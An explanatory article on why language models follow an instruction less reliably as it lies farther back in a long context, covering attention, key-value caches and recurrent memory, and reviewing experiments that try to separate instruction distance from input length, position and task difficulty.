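# Instruction distance: why language models follow an instruction less well as it recedes in a long text

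## How a language model carries an instruction through a long text

Instruction distance is the number of tokens (the small units of text a language model reads and writes) between an instruction and the point in the output where the model has to follow it. People steer language models mostly by writing instructions into the text that the model continues. An instruction is close to the words it governs in a short exchange, but they can be a book's length apart in a long session. Models then tend to break rules they followed earlier, even though those rules are still in the text. Researchers disagree about why. One hypothesis attributes the problem to how models compress and retain information over long sequences, as well as to their architecture, the plan of computations their designers chose.

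Suppose a user starts a session with a drafting assistant by typing a 50-token rule to give every price in euros, with the original currency in brackets, including in tables and summaries. One price comes up 1,000 tokens later and another 100,000 tokens later. The rule applies equally to both, but whether the model is equally likely to follow it depends on what happens to those 50 tokens in between.

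### Tokens, attention and the cache

A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that an English token is about three-quarters of a word, so the euro rule is about 37 words long and 100,000 tokens make a novel of 75,000 words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, lists a window of 1 million tokens for the newest models, so both prices fall well inside it. According to Anthropic, earlier turns of a conversation stay in the window in full, but accuracy and recall still decline as the token count grows.

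Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in each layer where one token's vector takes in material from the others. For every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value. Roughly, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) puts it, the query represents the information that the token needs, the key represents what it has to offer, and the value is the content it contributes. For the token at position *t*, the layer then computes

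$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad o_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j .$$

Here $q_t$ is the query of the current token, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of the token at position *j*. The dot product $q_t\cdot k_j$ is a single number, large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing it by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each query and key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function then turns the scores into the weights $\alpha_{t,j}$. The exponential, exp, makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all positions *i* up to *t* makes the weights add up to 1. The output $o_t$ is a weighted average of the values. Each layer has several attention heads, which run this computation in parallel with different learned weights.

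The rule's attention share is the sum of the weights on its 50 tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, wrote this share as π(*t*) for the instructions at the start of a conversation. If an attention head spread its weight evenly, the share would be about 5 percent at the first price and 0.05 percent at the second, but real heads spread their weight very unevenly.

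The sums in the formula stop at *t* because of the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A model writes from left to right, so later tokens do not exist yet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the keys and values of past tokens therefore never change, so a program can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache's size at 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google. At that rate, the euro rule takes up about 7 megabytes.

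In a full cache, the vectors stored for the rule are numerically identical at a distance of 100,000 tokens and at 1,000. The query that has to match them is different, and the softmax denominator includes more keys. The rule's vectors were computed before the rest of the session existed, so they contain no information about which price is coming, and the later token's query has to produce the match.

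The attention formula does not depend on token positions, so shuffling the earlier key-value pairs leaves the average unchanged. Designers therefore add a position encoding. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) surveys the main kinds. The original transformer added a vector to each token for its absolute position. Later methods use the distance between two tokens. One of them, ALiBi, subtracts from the attention score a penalty that grows linearly with distance. Rotary encoding is the de facto standard, according to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026). It rotates queries and keys, two entries at a time, through angles proportional to their positions, so that position affects the dot product only through the distance between the two tokens.

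Each pair of entries turns at its own speed. With 128 entries per head and the classic settings, the slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn, so it has rotated 7 degrees at the first price and nearly two full turns at the second. Li points out that this rotation does not guarantee that attention fades steadily with distance, since each pair's contribution rises and falls as the distance grows.

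### Memory of a fixed size

A cache that grows with every token becomes expensive, and some models replace it in part with a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that the model updates token by token. Park, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *cuDNN Linear Attention*, start from the simplest version. Without the softmax, the whole past folds into a single matrix *S*:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t,\qquad o_t=q_tS_t .$$

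The product $k_t^{\top}v_t$ is a table of every entry of the key multiplied by every entry of the value. Adding it to *S* stores the value under that key, and multiplying *S* by a query reads it back. The matrix is the same size after 100,000 tokens as after 1,000, and Park and colleagues describe the matrix as a compressed form of the key-value cache. The drawback is that stored values can interfere with each other. If two tokens have the same key, reading returns the sum of their values, and neither can be recovered.

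Current versions add a decay gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old matrix before each write. Many also overwrite what the matrix holds under a key instead of adding to it. A gate fixed at 0.999 would leave 37 percent of the euro rule's trace at the first price and practically nothing at the second. But real gates depend on the input, so a model can learn to keep them near 1 when the content is worth keeping. Even then, the matrix's size limits how much it can hold.

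Several leading open models are hybrids, with a few attention layers among many recurrent ones. Park and colleagues list the Qwen3.8 family and Kimi K3 from China and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, counts 24 recurrent layers among the 32 in the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The state of those 24 layers holds about 12.6 million numbers however long the text is. The cache of the other 8 layers grows with the text, passing that size at 768 tokens and reaching about 1.6 billion numbers at the second price. Such a model keeps an intact record of the euro rule in 8 layers and blends the rule with everything else in the other 24.

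### Distance, length, position and turns

Several quantities grow together in the euro example, but other examples separate them. Input length is the total number of tokens the model receives, regardless of where the instruction appears. If the user pastes in a file of 100,000 tokens and types the rule underneath, the input is as long as before, but the instruction distance at the start of the answer is close to zero. Distance can also grow large after a short prompt, because every token the model writes adds to it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found the largest drops in compliance for requirements that apply at the end of a response, when the model has already written hundreds of tokens on the task.

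Position in the prompt also differs from instruction distance. The euro rule is at the beginning of the prompt for both prices, but it is 100 times farther from one than from the other. Turns, the messages that the two parties exchange, are a poor measure of distance because fifty short questions can take up fewer tokens than one pasted contract. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gave models a constraint in the first turn and checked every reply over 50 turns. This is close to how people use assistants, but turns, input length and instruction distance all rise together, so a decline in compliance cannot by itself show which of them caused it.

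Experimenters can do better by holding some of these quantities fixed. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) keeps the relevant evidence the same and lengthens only the text around it. This isolates the effect of extra text, though the gap between the evidence and the question can also widen. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had a model copy meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules, and recorded where in the answer each replacement was due. A statistical model could then estimate the effect of the text's length separately from that of a word's place in the answer.

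### Retention, recall and compliance

"The model forgot the rule" can mean a failure of at least three things: retention, recall or compliance. Retention means that information about the rule still exists in the model's cache or internal state. Recall means that the model can state the rule when asked. Compliance means that the output obeys the rule without a reminder. These do not form a chain in which compliance requires recall and recall requires retention.

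A model can restate an instruction correctly and still fail to follow it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with hard constraints, such as a budget limit, and over six turns kept pressing them to make their proposals more novel or more elaborate. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the constraints. Across all the multi-turn runs, the last restatement was 97.3 percent accurate on average. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of pressured runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but still stretched or broke one ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Every model's rate was higher with GPT-5.4 as the judge, because it judged more strictly.

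Most of the failures Opus found were stretches, not outright breaches. The conversations were also short by design, so these numbers reflect the effect of pressure much more than that of distance. The brief stayed in the context window throughout, so the restatements show that a model could reproduce text available to it, and Kruthof avoids calling this a test of memory. Still, a model may well be breaking a rule it can recite. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) makes the same distinction for long dialogues and attributes the failure more to difficulty applying a constraint than to difficulty accessing it.

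Recall can also fail while the model still follows the instruction. The assistant might keep writing prices in euros but, when the user asks for the exact rule, leave out the part about brackets. Quoting a rule and applying it are different tasks, and a model can be better trained for one than the other.

A model can lose an instruction without anyone noticing. Suppose a user asks for amounts in euros at the start of a session, and the software later drops that part of the text to save memory. If the report concerns French suppliers, the model will probably write euros anyway, and if the user asks what the currency rule was, it may guess correctly. Compliance is therefore weak evidence of retention unless the rule requires something the model would not do unasked. To guard against this, Canaverde and colleagues checked each constraint against responses to 100 tasks that did not mention it.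 They kept the constraint only if every judge found that at least 70 percent of the responses broke it.

### A weak and a strong form of the hypothesis

The weak form of the hypothesis is that the decline of compliance with distance depends on what training has taught a model to keep and look up, as well as on its architecture. Evidence for it would be two models with the same architecture that comply differently at the same distance because they were trained differently. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports a similar difference in retrieval. Fine-tuning two hybrid models on step-by-step reasoning traces damaged their ability to retrieve items from far back in a text, while ordinary instruction tuning of the same models largely preserved that ability and often improved it. This supports the weak form but does not settle it, because retrieving a planted item is not the same as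 obeying a rule.

The weak form would be less plausible if models with the same architecture but very different training all lost compliance along the same curve. It would also be less plausible if the decline disappeared once experimenters held input length and difficulty constant, because distance would then have no effect to explain. The weak form is easy to satisfy, since almost everything a trained network does depends somewhat on its training. The more important question is how much of the decline a change in training can remove.

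The strong form is that the instruction's information is lost. By the second price, nothing in the model's state would show whether the session began with the euro rule. This can happen in a purely recurrent model because every write alters its only record of the text. It can also happen when software deletes entries from a cache. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) classes this deletion as irrecoverable loss. Compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, also loses the rule if the summary omits it.

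An ordinary transformer is another matter, because it deletes nothing within its window. Qasim and colleagues removed the cache from six models altogether, recomputed the keys and values from scratch, and got the same output token for token. Five methods that evict entries to save space matched the original output on only 5 to 28 percent of tokens. (Some transformers are less ordinary than they look: 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3-4B attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and just 5 attend to the whole text.)

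A transformer with full attention compresses what it reads each time it produces a token. Everything relevant in 100,000 tokens has to fit into one vector of fixed width, the final state of the last token. The stored representations of earlier tokens stay intact, so the model can read them again for the next token, whereas a recurrent model compresses the text as it stores it.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one over a model's random starting weights, different prompts produce different last-token states, and that training preserves this. They found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons across six models. Taken alone, this result would make the strong form false for transformers.

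But two states can differ by too little to matter. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that the final states of certain pairs of sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, until the computer's arithmetic can't distinguish them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) rounded the hidden states of real models and found that no two prompts tested shared a state at 8 bits, but some did at 4 bits. So a strong form could hold in a transformer, at least for special inputs. However, the proof by Barbero and colleagues concerns sequences that differ only in a repeated last token, whereas the euro rule is followed by a novel's worth of varied text. Their demonstration also suggests that distance is not the cause. When Google's Gemini 1.5 was shown a long row of ones with a single zero, it began to miss the zero at about 300 digits if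 the zero came last, and did considerably better if it came first, where the euro rule is.

The strong form would gain support if a model could not produce the rule at 100,000 tokens, however the user asked, and no analysis could recover the rule from the model's internal states. Correct recall of the rule at the moment the model violates it counts against the strong form. So does renewed compliance after the user writes "remember the rule from the start of the session" without restating the rule. This reminder adds no information about euros or brackets, so if the model then starts to comply with both parts, it still had that information. Repeating the rule in full is a worse test, because it would restore compliance whether the model had lost the original or merely ignored it.

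## Experiments that separate distance from length and difficulty

When a model breaks a rule late in a session, it usually has more work to do by then, as well as more text in its context. *LongIns* (Gavin, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the two effects. It gave models exams to mark, ranging from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Each exam is a series of questions with answers filled in, roughly a tenth of them wrong, and the model has to list the numbers of the questions answered wrongly. A description of the task might state that the questions are multiple-choice physics and that each answer must be a letter from a to e. This description comes once, before the first question, in one version of the exam (GIST), and before every question in the other (LIST).

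Longer exams are harder in both versions because they contain more questions, about 230 in the longest. But the later questions get farther from the description only in GIST. If that distance lowers scores, they should fall more in GIST than in LIST, and the difference between the two drops roughly measures the effect of distance. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the model flags.

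| Model | GIST, 256 to 16,384 tokens | Fall | LIST, 256 to 16,384 tokens | Fall | Difference between the falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 69.2 to 12.0 | 57.2 | 60.3 to 34.2 | 26.1 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o | 70.9 to 31.5 | 39.4 | 74.9 to 54.3 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 45.7 to 3.1 | 42.6 | 67.7 to 37.2 | 30.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.6 to 40.9 | 28.7 | 71.6 to 44.9 | 26.7 | 2.0 |

Giving the description with every question removes about half of the fall for GPT-4o and GLM-4, and almost none of it for GPT-4-Turbo. Nine models have usable scores at both lengths in both versions. All nine fall further in GIST, but for six the difference between the two falls is less than 4 points. Some of those small differences are hard to interpret because the models' scores could hardly fall any further. Yi-Spark, for example, ends near 1 in both versions. But GPT-4-Turbo still scores above 40,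 so distance from the description probably made little difference to its marking.

The comparison is seriously flawed because LIST repeats the description as well as bringing it closer. At 256 tokens, where no question is far from the description, DeepSeek-Chat already scores 22 points higher in LIST, which suggests that repetition or layout matters apart from distance. GLM-4 scores 9 points lower in LIST at that length, so part of its large difference comes from a lower starting point.

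The description is also a fairly weak instruction. In GIST, the order to find the wrong answers comes again at the end of the exam, right before the model replies, and a model can often guess from a multiple-choice question what a proper answer looks like. The published tables contain at least one error, too. Six small models have exactly the same scores at every length in GIST and in a third version that mixes different tasks, which two different tests would hardly produce. (The count of nine above leaves out the only one of the six that would otherwise qualify.)

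### Padding that leaves the task unchanged

Padding lengthens a text without giving the model more questions to answer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models could often solve and split each into evidence and a question. In the simplest task, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three of them. The other tasks come from the standard tests GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and HumanEval (short programs). Du and colleagues then padded the problems with up to 30,000 tokens.

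Length, position and distance are tied together in any such experiment. Suppose *a* tokens come before the evidence and *d* tokens come between the evidence and the answer. Ignoring the short evidence and question themselves, the input length is

$$n=a+d .$$

Changing one of these quantities always changes at least one of the others. Adding padding between the evidence and the question raises *d* and *n*. Adding it before the evidence raises *a* and *n* but leaves *d* unchanged. Moving the evidence within a text of fixed length raises *a* and lowers *d*, or the reverse.

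Du and colleagues tried padding in both places. They also partly avoided the equation's constraint by masking the padding in one condition, so that the model could not attend to it. The position numbers still counted up through the masked padding, which left the evidence 30,000 positions from the question, but the padding added no keys to the attention formula and so took no attention share from the evidence. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each kind of padding.

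| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace before both | Masked padding between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, variables | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
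| Mistral-7B, variables | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Essays lowered accuracy more than whitespace did in every row, so the content of the padding matters. But whitespace, which carries almost no content, still lowered both models' accuracy when it was placed before the evidence, with the evidence and question side by side. Length can therefore reduce accuracy even when distance stays the same.

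The difference between the two whitespace columns is an estimate of what distance adds to that. For Llama, distance adds 28 points of loss on the variables and 13 on HumanEval, but practically nothing on GSM8K or MMLU. For Mistral, it adds 22 points on GSM8K, 11 on the variables, 4 on MMLU and 1 on HumanEval. Distance seems to have a real effect, but its size varies too much by model and task to be described by a single figure.

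The masked condition is the most informative about the causes of the problem. Both models lost accuracy on all four tasks even though no extra text competed for attention, so crowding can't explain the loss. The remaining difference from the short problem is the gap in position numbers, and Du and colleagues connect their result to earlier work that attributes the problem to a bias in the distances models are trained on. That would fit the weak form of the hypothesis. But ordinary training text doesn't contain gaps of 30,000 positions, so some of the loss may come from the input being unusual. Llama did worse on GSM8K and HumanEval with masked padding than with visible whitespace, which is hard to explain by distance alone.

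The figures are also noisy. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and Mistral's unpadded score on GSM8K varies from 64.2 to 70.6 between runs. With masked padding, Llama's score on the variables task fell by 35 points at 7,500 tokens, 24 at 15,000, 70 at 26,250 and 50 at 30,000. The general decline is clear enough, but a difference of a few points between two results is weak evidence of a real effect.

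To check recall, Du and colleagues asked the models in separate runs to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any slip as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays in between, Llama recited 97 percent of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without padding, but its accuracy on them fell by 24 points. On HumanEval, its exact recitations fell by 11 points and its accuracy by 48. The title's "perfect retrieval" overstates some of the results, since Mistral's exact recitations of MMLU problems fell by 29 points. Still, most of the loss in accuracy on most tasks occurred where recall was good, much as the models Kruthof tested broke constraints that they could restate.

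Larger commercial models held up better. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace between evidence and question, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly and lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and 3.1 on HumanEval. Gemini 2.0 also added perfectly, gained 6.2 points on GSM8K, and lost 3.9 on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval. Anthropic's Claude lost 6.0 points on GSM8K and 67.6 on MMLU. Its MMLU score fell to 14.6 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so refusals or badly formatted answers seem likelier than poor reasoning. Claude's rows for adding the variables and for HumanEval are identical, so at least one must be a mistake.

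Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. On GSM8K problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. On two question-answering tasks from RULER, an established long-text benchmark, GPT-4o gained between 0 and 4 points. Mistral gained 5.6 points even on problems with no padding, so part of its improvement is unrelated to length. The results show that the model could still recover the evidence from the long text. But the second prompt removes both length and distance, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

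### The gap between two pieces of information

To follow the euro rule, a model has to combine the rule with a price. Two studies from 2024 measured how well models combine pieces of information as the gap between them grows. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, kept the input at about 32,000 tokens. In one task, the model had to find the ten rows of a large table that matched a given country. The researchers spread these rows out in 16 steps, from adjacent to evenly spaced across the table, and varied the starting point at random so that position would not account for the result.

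The eleven models in their results found, on average, 96 percent of the rows when the rows were side by side, 69 percent at the next spacing and 67 percent at the widest. By their formula, neighboring rows are about 240 tokens apart at that next spacing and about 3,600 at the widest. The first 240 tokens of separation lowered the share found by 27 points and the following 3,300 lowered it by 2, so the harm did not grow steadily with distance. It seems to depend mostly on whether the rows form a single block, which a model can find once and copy.

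When Tian and colleagues kept the ten rows together and moved the whole block through the table, position hardly mattered for the stronger models. GPT-4o-mini found at least 96 percent of the rows wherever the block was, and Gemini 1.5 Flash found at least 99.5 percent. Qwen 2.5-7B fell to 45 percent at one position, but the 14B version never dropped below 80 percent. The 14B model was much less sensitive to position, but even the 72B version lost accuracy when the rows were apart.

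These tests gave the request both before and after the table, so it was never far from the answer. Tian and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5-14B with the request in only one place. Both models did much worse with the request at the end, close to the answer, than with it at the beginning, about 32,000 tokens away. When the request comes first, the causal mask lets the model process every row with the country already in its context.

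*Lost-in-Distance* (Firooz, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2024) found an effect of the gap in much shorter texts. Each prompt listed the neighbors of two nodes in a random network, and the model had to count the neighbors they had in common. The prompts averaged only about 660 to 1,260 tokens, depending on the notation. Firooz and colleagues grouped the common neighbors at the beginning, middle or end of each list, which gave nine combinations of positions.

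Accuracy was highest when the common neighbors came at the end of the first list and the beginning of the second. This put them closest together, but also in the middle of the prompt, where models often use information least well. Moving the common neighbors in the second list to its end cut accuracy by up to 50 percent. But a shorter gap did not always help. In one notation, with the first list's common neighbors at the beginning, accuracy fell from 40 to 20 percent as the second list's moved from the end of the prompt toward the middle, closer to the first.

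Firooz and colleagues proposed that the two effects multiply:

$$F(p_1,p_2)=\gamma\,G(p_1)\,G(p_2)\,H(|p_2-p_1|).$$

*F* is accuracy with the two groups at positions $p_1$ and $p_2$. *G* is the effect of a single position, measured with GPT-4 on a simpler lookup task. *H* is the effect of the gap, and γ is a scaling constant. Adding *H* reduced the typical prediction error on held-out prompts from 27.1 to 14.5 points in the first notation, from 22.4 to 13.6 in the second and from 26.7 to 17.4 in the third.

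That support is weaker than it looks, because *H* has a free value for each of the five possible gaps, and the experiment has only nine combinations of positions, which presumably appear in both the fitted and the held-out prompts. *G* also comes from prompts about five times as long, so the values of *H* could reflect errors in *G* as well as the effect of distance. The high accuracy for neighboring groups in the middle of the prompt is better evidence, because a preference for the beginning and end would make accuracy low there.

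In both studies, the harm appears within a few hundred tokens, so it may have little to do with how well a model follows a rule after 100,000 tokens.

### Length as a share of the context window

An input of 30,000 tokens nearly fills the 32,000-token window of the Mistral model that Du and colleagues used, but takes up less than a quarter of Llama's. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, therefore measured input length as a fraction of each model's window. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed the relevant facts at the beginning, middle or end of filler text that took up 6 to 100 percent of the window.

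When the input took up no more than about half the context window, accuracy followed the familiar U shape, higher for facts at either end than for facts in the middle. With longer inputs, the advantage of the beginning faded while that of the end remained, so accuracy in a nearly full window declined with distance from the end. With a full window, for example, Llama 3-70B did best with facts at the end, next best with facts in the middle and worst with facts at the beginning.

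If this pattern carries over to rules, distance as a share of the context window should predict when they fail better than distance in tokens. When the euro rule is 100,000 tokens before a price, that distance is 78 percent of a 128,000-token window but only 10 percent of a million-token window. Being at the beginning of the text would still help the rule in the model with the larger window, but no longer in the other. This is an extrapolation, because Veseli and colleagues tested no model with a million-token window, and an advertised window is partly a commercial choice. The pattern does suggest that the lengths a model trained on matter. Veseli and colleagues similarly guess that the U shape is strongest at lengths where training text is plentiful.

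Veseli and colleagues also paired each reasoning problem with a question about one of the facts it needed. Qwen 2.5-32B solved 82 percent of the reasoning problems when it answered the paired question correctly and 38 percent when it did not. When models answered the paired question correctly, position made much less difference, and for some models almost none. The researchers conclude that position affects reasoning mostly because models fail to find the facts.

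This appears to contradict Du and colleagues, whose models recited the facts and still got the problems wrong. The two results are compatible if retrieval failures cause most of the differences between positions at a given length, while added length lowers accuracy at every position. Veseli and colleagues also tested retrieval with true-or-false questions, which a model that has not found the fact will still get right about half the time. Such questions are a much weaker check than word-for-word recitation.

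### Moving a whole task away from the answer

In the padding experiments, the question always came right before the answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, also moved the question. They put a complete GSM8K problem in the middle or at the end of a text of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. In the longest texts, a problem in the middle has about 32,000 tokens of filler after it. Moving the problem doesn't change the input length, or the difficulty of the task unless the filler makes the problem harder to pick out.

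The effect of position depended almost entirely on the filler. When the filler was other GSM8K problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent of problems placed at the end of the longest text and 8 percent of those placed in the middle. With encyclopedia and news text as filler, it did 2 points better in the middle than at the end. Zhang and colleagues tested five models with this neutral filler, and three of them, including MiMo-v2-Flash, stayed within 4 points of their end-position accuracy at all three lengths. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points at the greatest length, but the drop was not statistically significant. Only Qwen 2.5-7B clearly declined, by 29 points at 32,000 tokens and 30 at 64,000.

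Putting about 32,000 tokens between a task and its answer did not measurably lower the scores of the three stable models. This is strong evidence against the idea that distance alone can make a model stop following its instructions. However, Zhang and colleagues used 50 problems per condition, which gives a score near 50 percent a margin of error of about 14 points, so they could have missed a small loss.

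When the models failed, they often answered one of the filler problems instead. When the target problem was in the middle, 76 percent of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. Some of those matches are coincidences, because answers in school mathematics are often small whole numbers, but the difference is too large for coincidence to be the main reason. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, because the filler consisted of unanswered questions, they may have measured the effect of distraction rather than position.

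Newer models did better, but only when the filler around the problem consisted of worked solutions. With that filler, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 stayed within 6 points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens. With unanswered questions as filler, all four of the newer models in the study lost between 16 and 56 points across the three lengths. Unanswered questions look just like the real task because, unlike solved problems, they aren't visibly finished. A model could similarly follow the euro rule less well if the session also contained a pasted style guide with a rule to give prices in dollars.

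Zhang and colleagues also repeated the problem without bringing it closer. With two copies in the middle of an 8,000-token text full of unanswered questions, Kimi k2.5's score rose from 40 to 92 percent, close to the 94 percent it reached with the problem at the end. MiMo-v2-Flash rose from 22 to 70 percent, while Qwen 2.5-7B, tested with worked solutions, stayed at 4 percent. Repetition alone seems able to raise scores much as closeness does, at least for some models. This makes it more likely that LIST's advantage over GIST came partly from the many copies of the description.

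GSM8K problems are easy for current models, so they may hide a drop in accuracy. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gives some evidence for this. It reports 50 attempts at each of 30 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with and without a long stretch of extra input. The extra input lowered accuracy mainly on the medium and hard problems, and it also shortened the models' reasoning. A few hundred tokens could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18 percent on average, and longer inputs shortened it by 50 percent.

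Shorter reasoning would explain why adding harmless text can lower a model's performance even when the model finds everything it needs. It could also make the model follow rules less well, since less reasoning leaves fewer chances to check a draft against them. But this effect would come from input length rather than distance, so it would be the same for a rule at the top of the input as for one at the bottom.

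### The number of rules

Difficulty also grows when a user adds rules, as users tend to do in a long session. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. A program checked every rule. Five rules concerned structure, such as the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence, and the rest required or forbade particular words. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

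| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Part of this decline would occur even if the model followed each rule as reliably in a long list as in a short one. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows all *N* of them with probability $p^N$. Claude Sonnet 5's score with 10 rules corresponds to a *p* of about 99.4 percent. At that rate, 77 percent of its essays should be perfect with 40 rules and 60 percent with 80. The actual figures are 23.8 percent and zero, so Sonnet also followed the average rule less reliably as the list grew. This is more striking because the harder structural rules make up half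 of the shortest list and only 3 percent of the longest. But dozens of required words are also hard to fit into a short essay, which has nothing to do with the model's memory.

None of this needs much distance, since even 160 short rules should take up only a few thousand tokens right before the essay. A study that adds a new rule at every turn of a conversation could therefore find a steep decline even if distance had no effect. To avoid this, a study can keep the number of active rules constant, or score each rule separately and compare old and new rules at the same point in the conversation.

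Eliav also moved the list of rules from the system prompt, the developer's opening instructions to the model, to the user's message. The system prompt contained nothing else, so the move barely changed the distance. With 160 rules, it raised Claude Haiku's average compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. A rule's position can matter because of who seems to be giving the rule. A study that compares a distant system prompt with a recent user message mixes that effect with the effect of distance.

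A second experiment in the same study has context length in its title but measures recall rather than compliance. Eliav generated an encyclopedia of invented star systems, guilds and creatures, gave models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it, and asked about single facts. Recall was nearly perfect up to 64,000 tokens, and beyond that it depended on the model and the format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku recalled 87 percent of the facts from a table and 38 percent from plain text.

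Some of the decline came from models not answering. When the facts were formatted with headings and bullets, three-quarters of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers at the greatest length were statements that it had insufficient information. According to Eliav, *Context Rot* (2025), by Hong, Troynikov and Huber of Chroma, had earlier tested 18 commercial models on 10,000 to 500,000 tokens and found none that retrieved reliably over its whole context window.

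Part of Eliav's experiment does bear on distance. Each longer text begins with the shorter ones, and Eliav asked the same 20 questions about the first 2,000 tokens at every length, so the facts needed to answer them stayed at the beginning while the text after them grew. Gemini Flash still answered them almost perfectly when the prompt contained about 470,000 tokens of encyclopedia text. At least one model can therefore recall facts from the beginning of a text several times longer than the euro example, but this doesn't show whether it would follow a rule placed there.

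### What none of these experiments tests

The missing experiment would use an input of 100,000 tokens that contains one copy of the euro rule, in neutral text, and ends with a request whose answer includes a price. The rule would move from 1,000 to 90,000 tokens before the request, with everything else unchanged. Since $n=a+d$ and $n$ is fixed, moving the rule farther from the request also moves it closer to the beginning, so this run alone couldn't separate the two effects. A second run would keep the rule at the same distance and add text before it, and a third would mask the text between the rule and the request. The measure would be whether the price follows the rule.

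Gavin and colleagues varied how far back an instruction was, but they also repeated the instruction. Zhang and colleagues kept the text's length fixed and moved a single copy, but it was a problem to solve, and the model had no other task in the meantime. Du and colleagues separated positional distance from competing text, but they did so for evidence rather than instructions, and only in two small models.

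These tasks also differ from a standing rule in a more basic way, because a question such as "what is the sum of these three variables?" tells the model what to look up. A request for a summary of supplier prices doesn't mention euros or brackets, so the model has to recall the rule without a cue. A model could pass every test of distant evidence in these studies and still fail to recall a rule when nothing in the request prompts it.

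## Rules given once in conversations, reasoning traces and agent sessions

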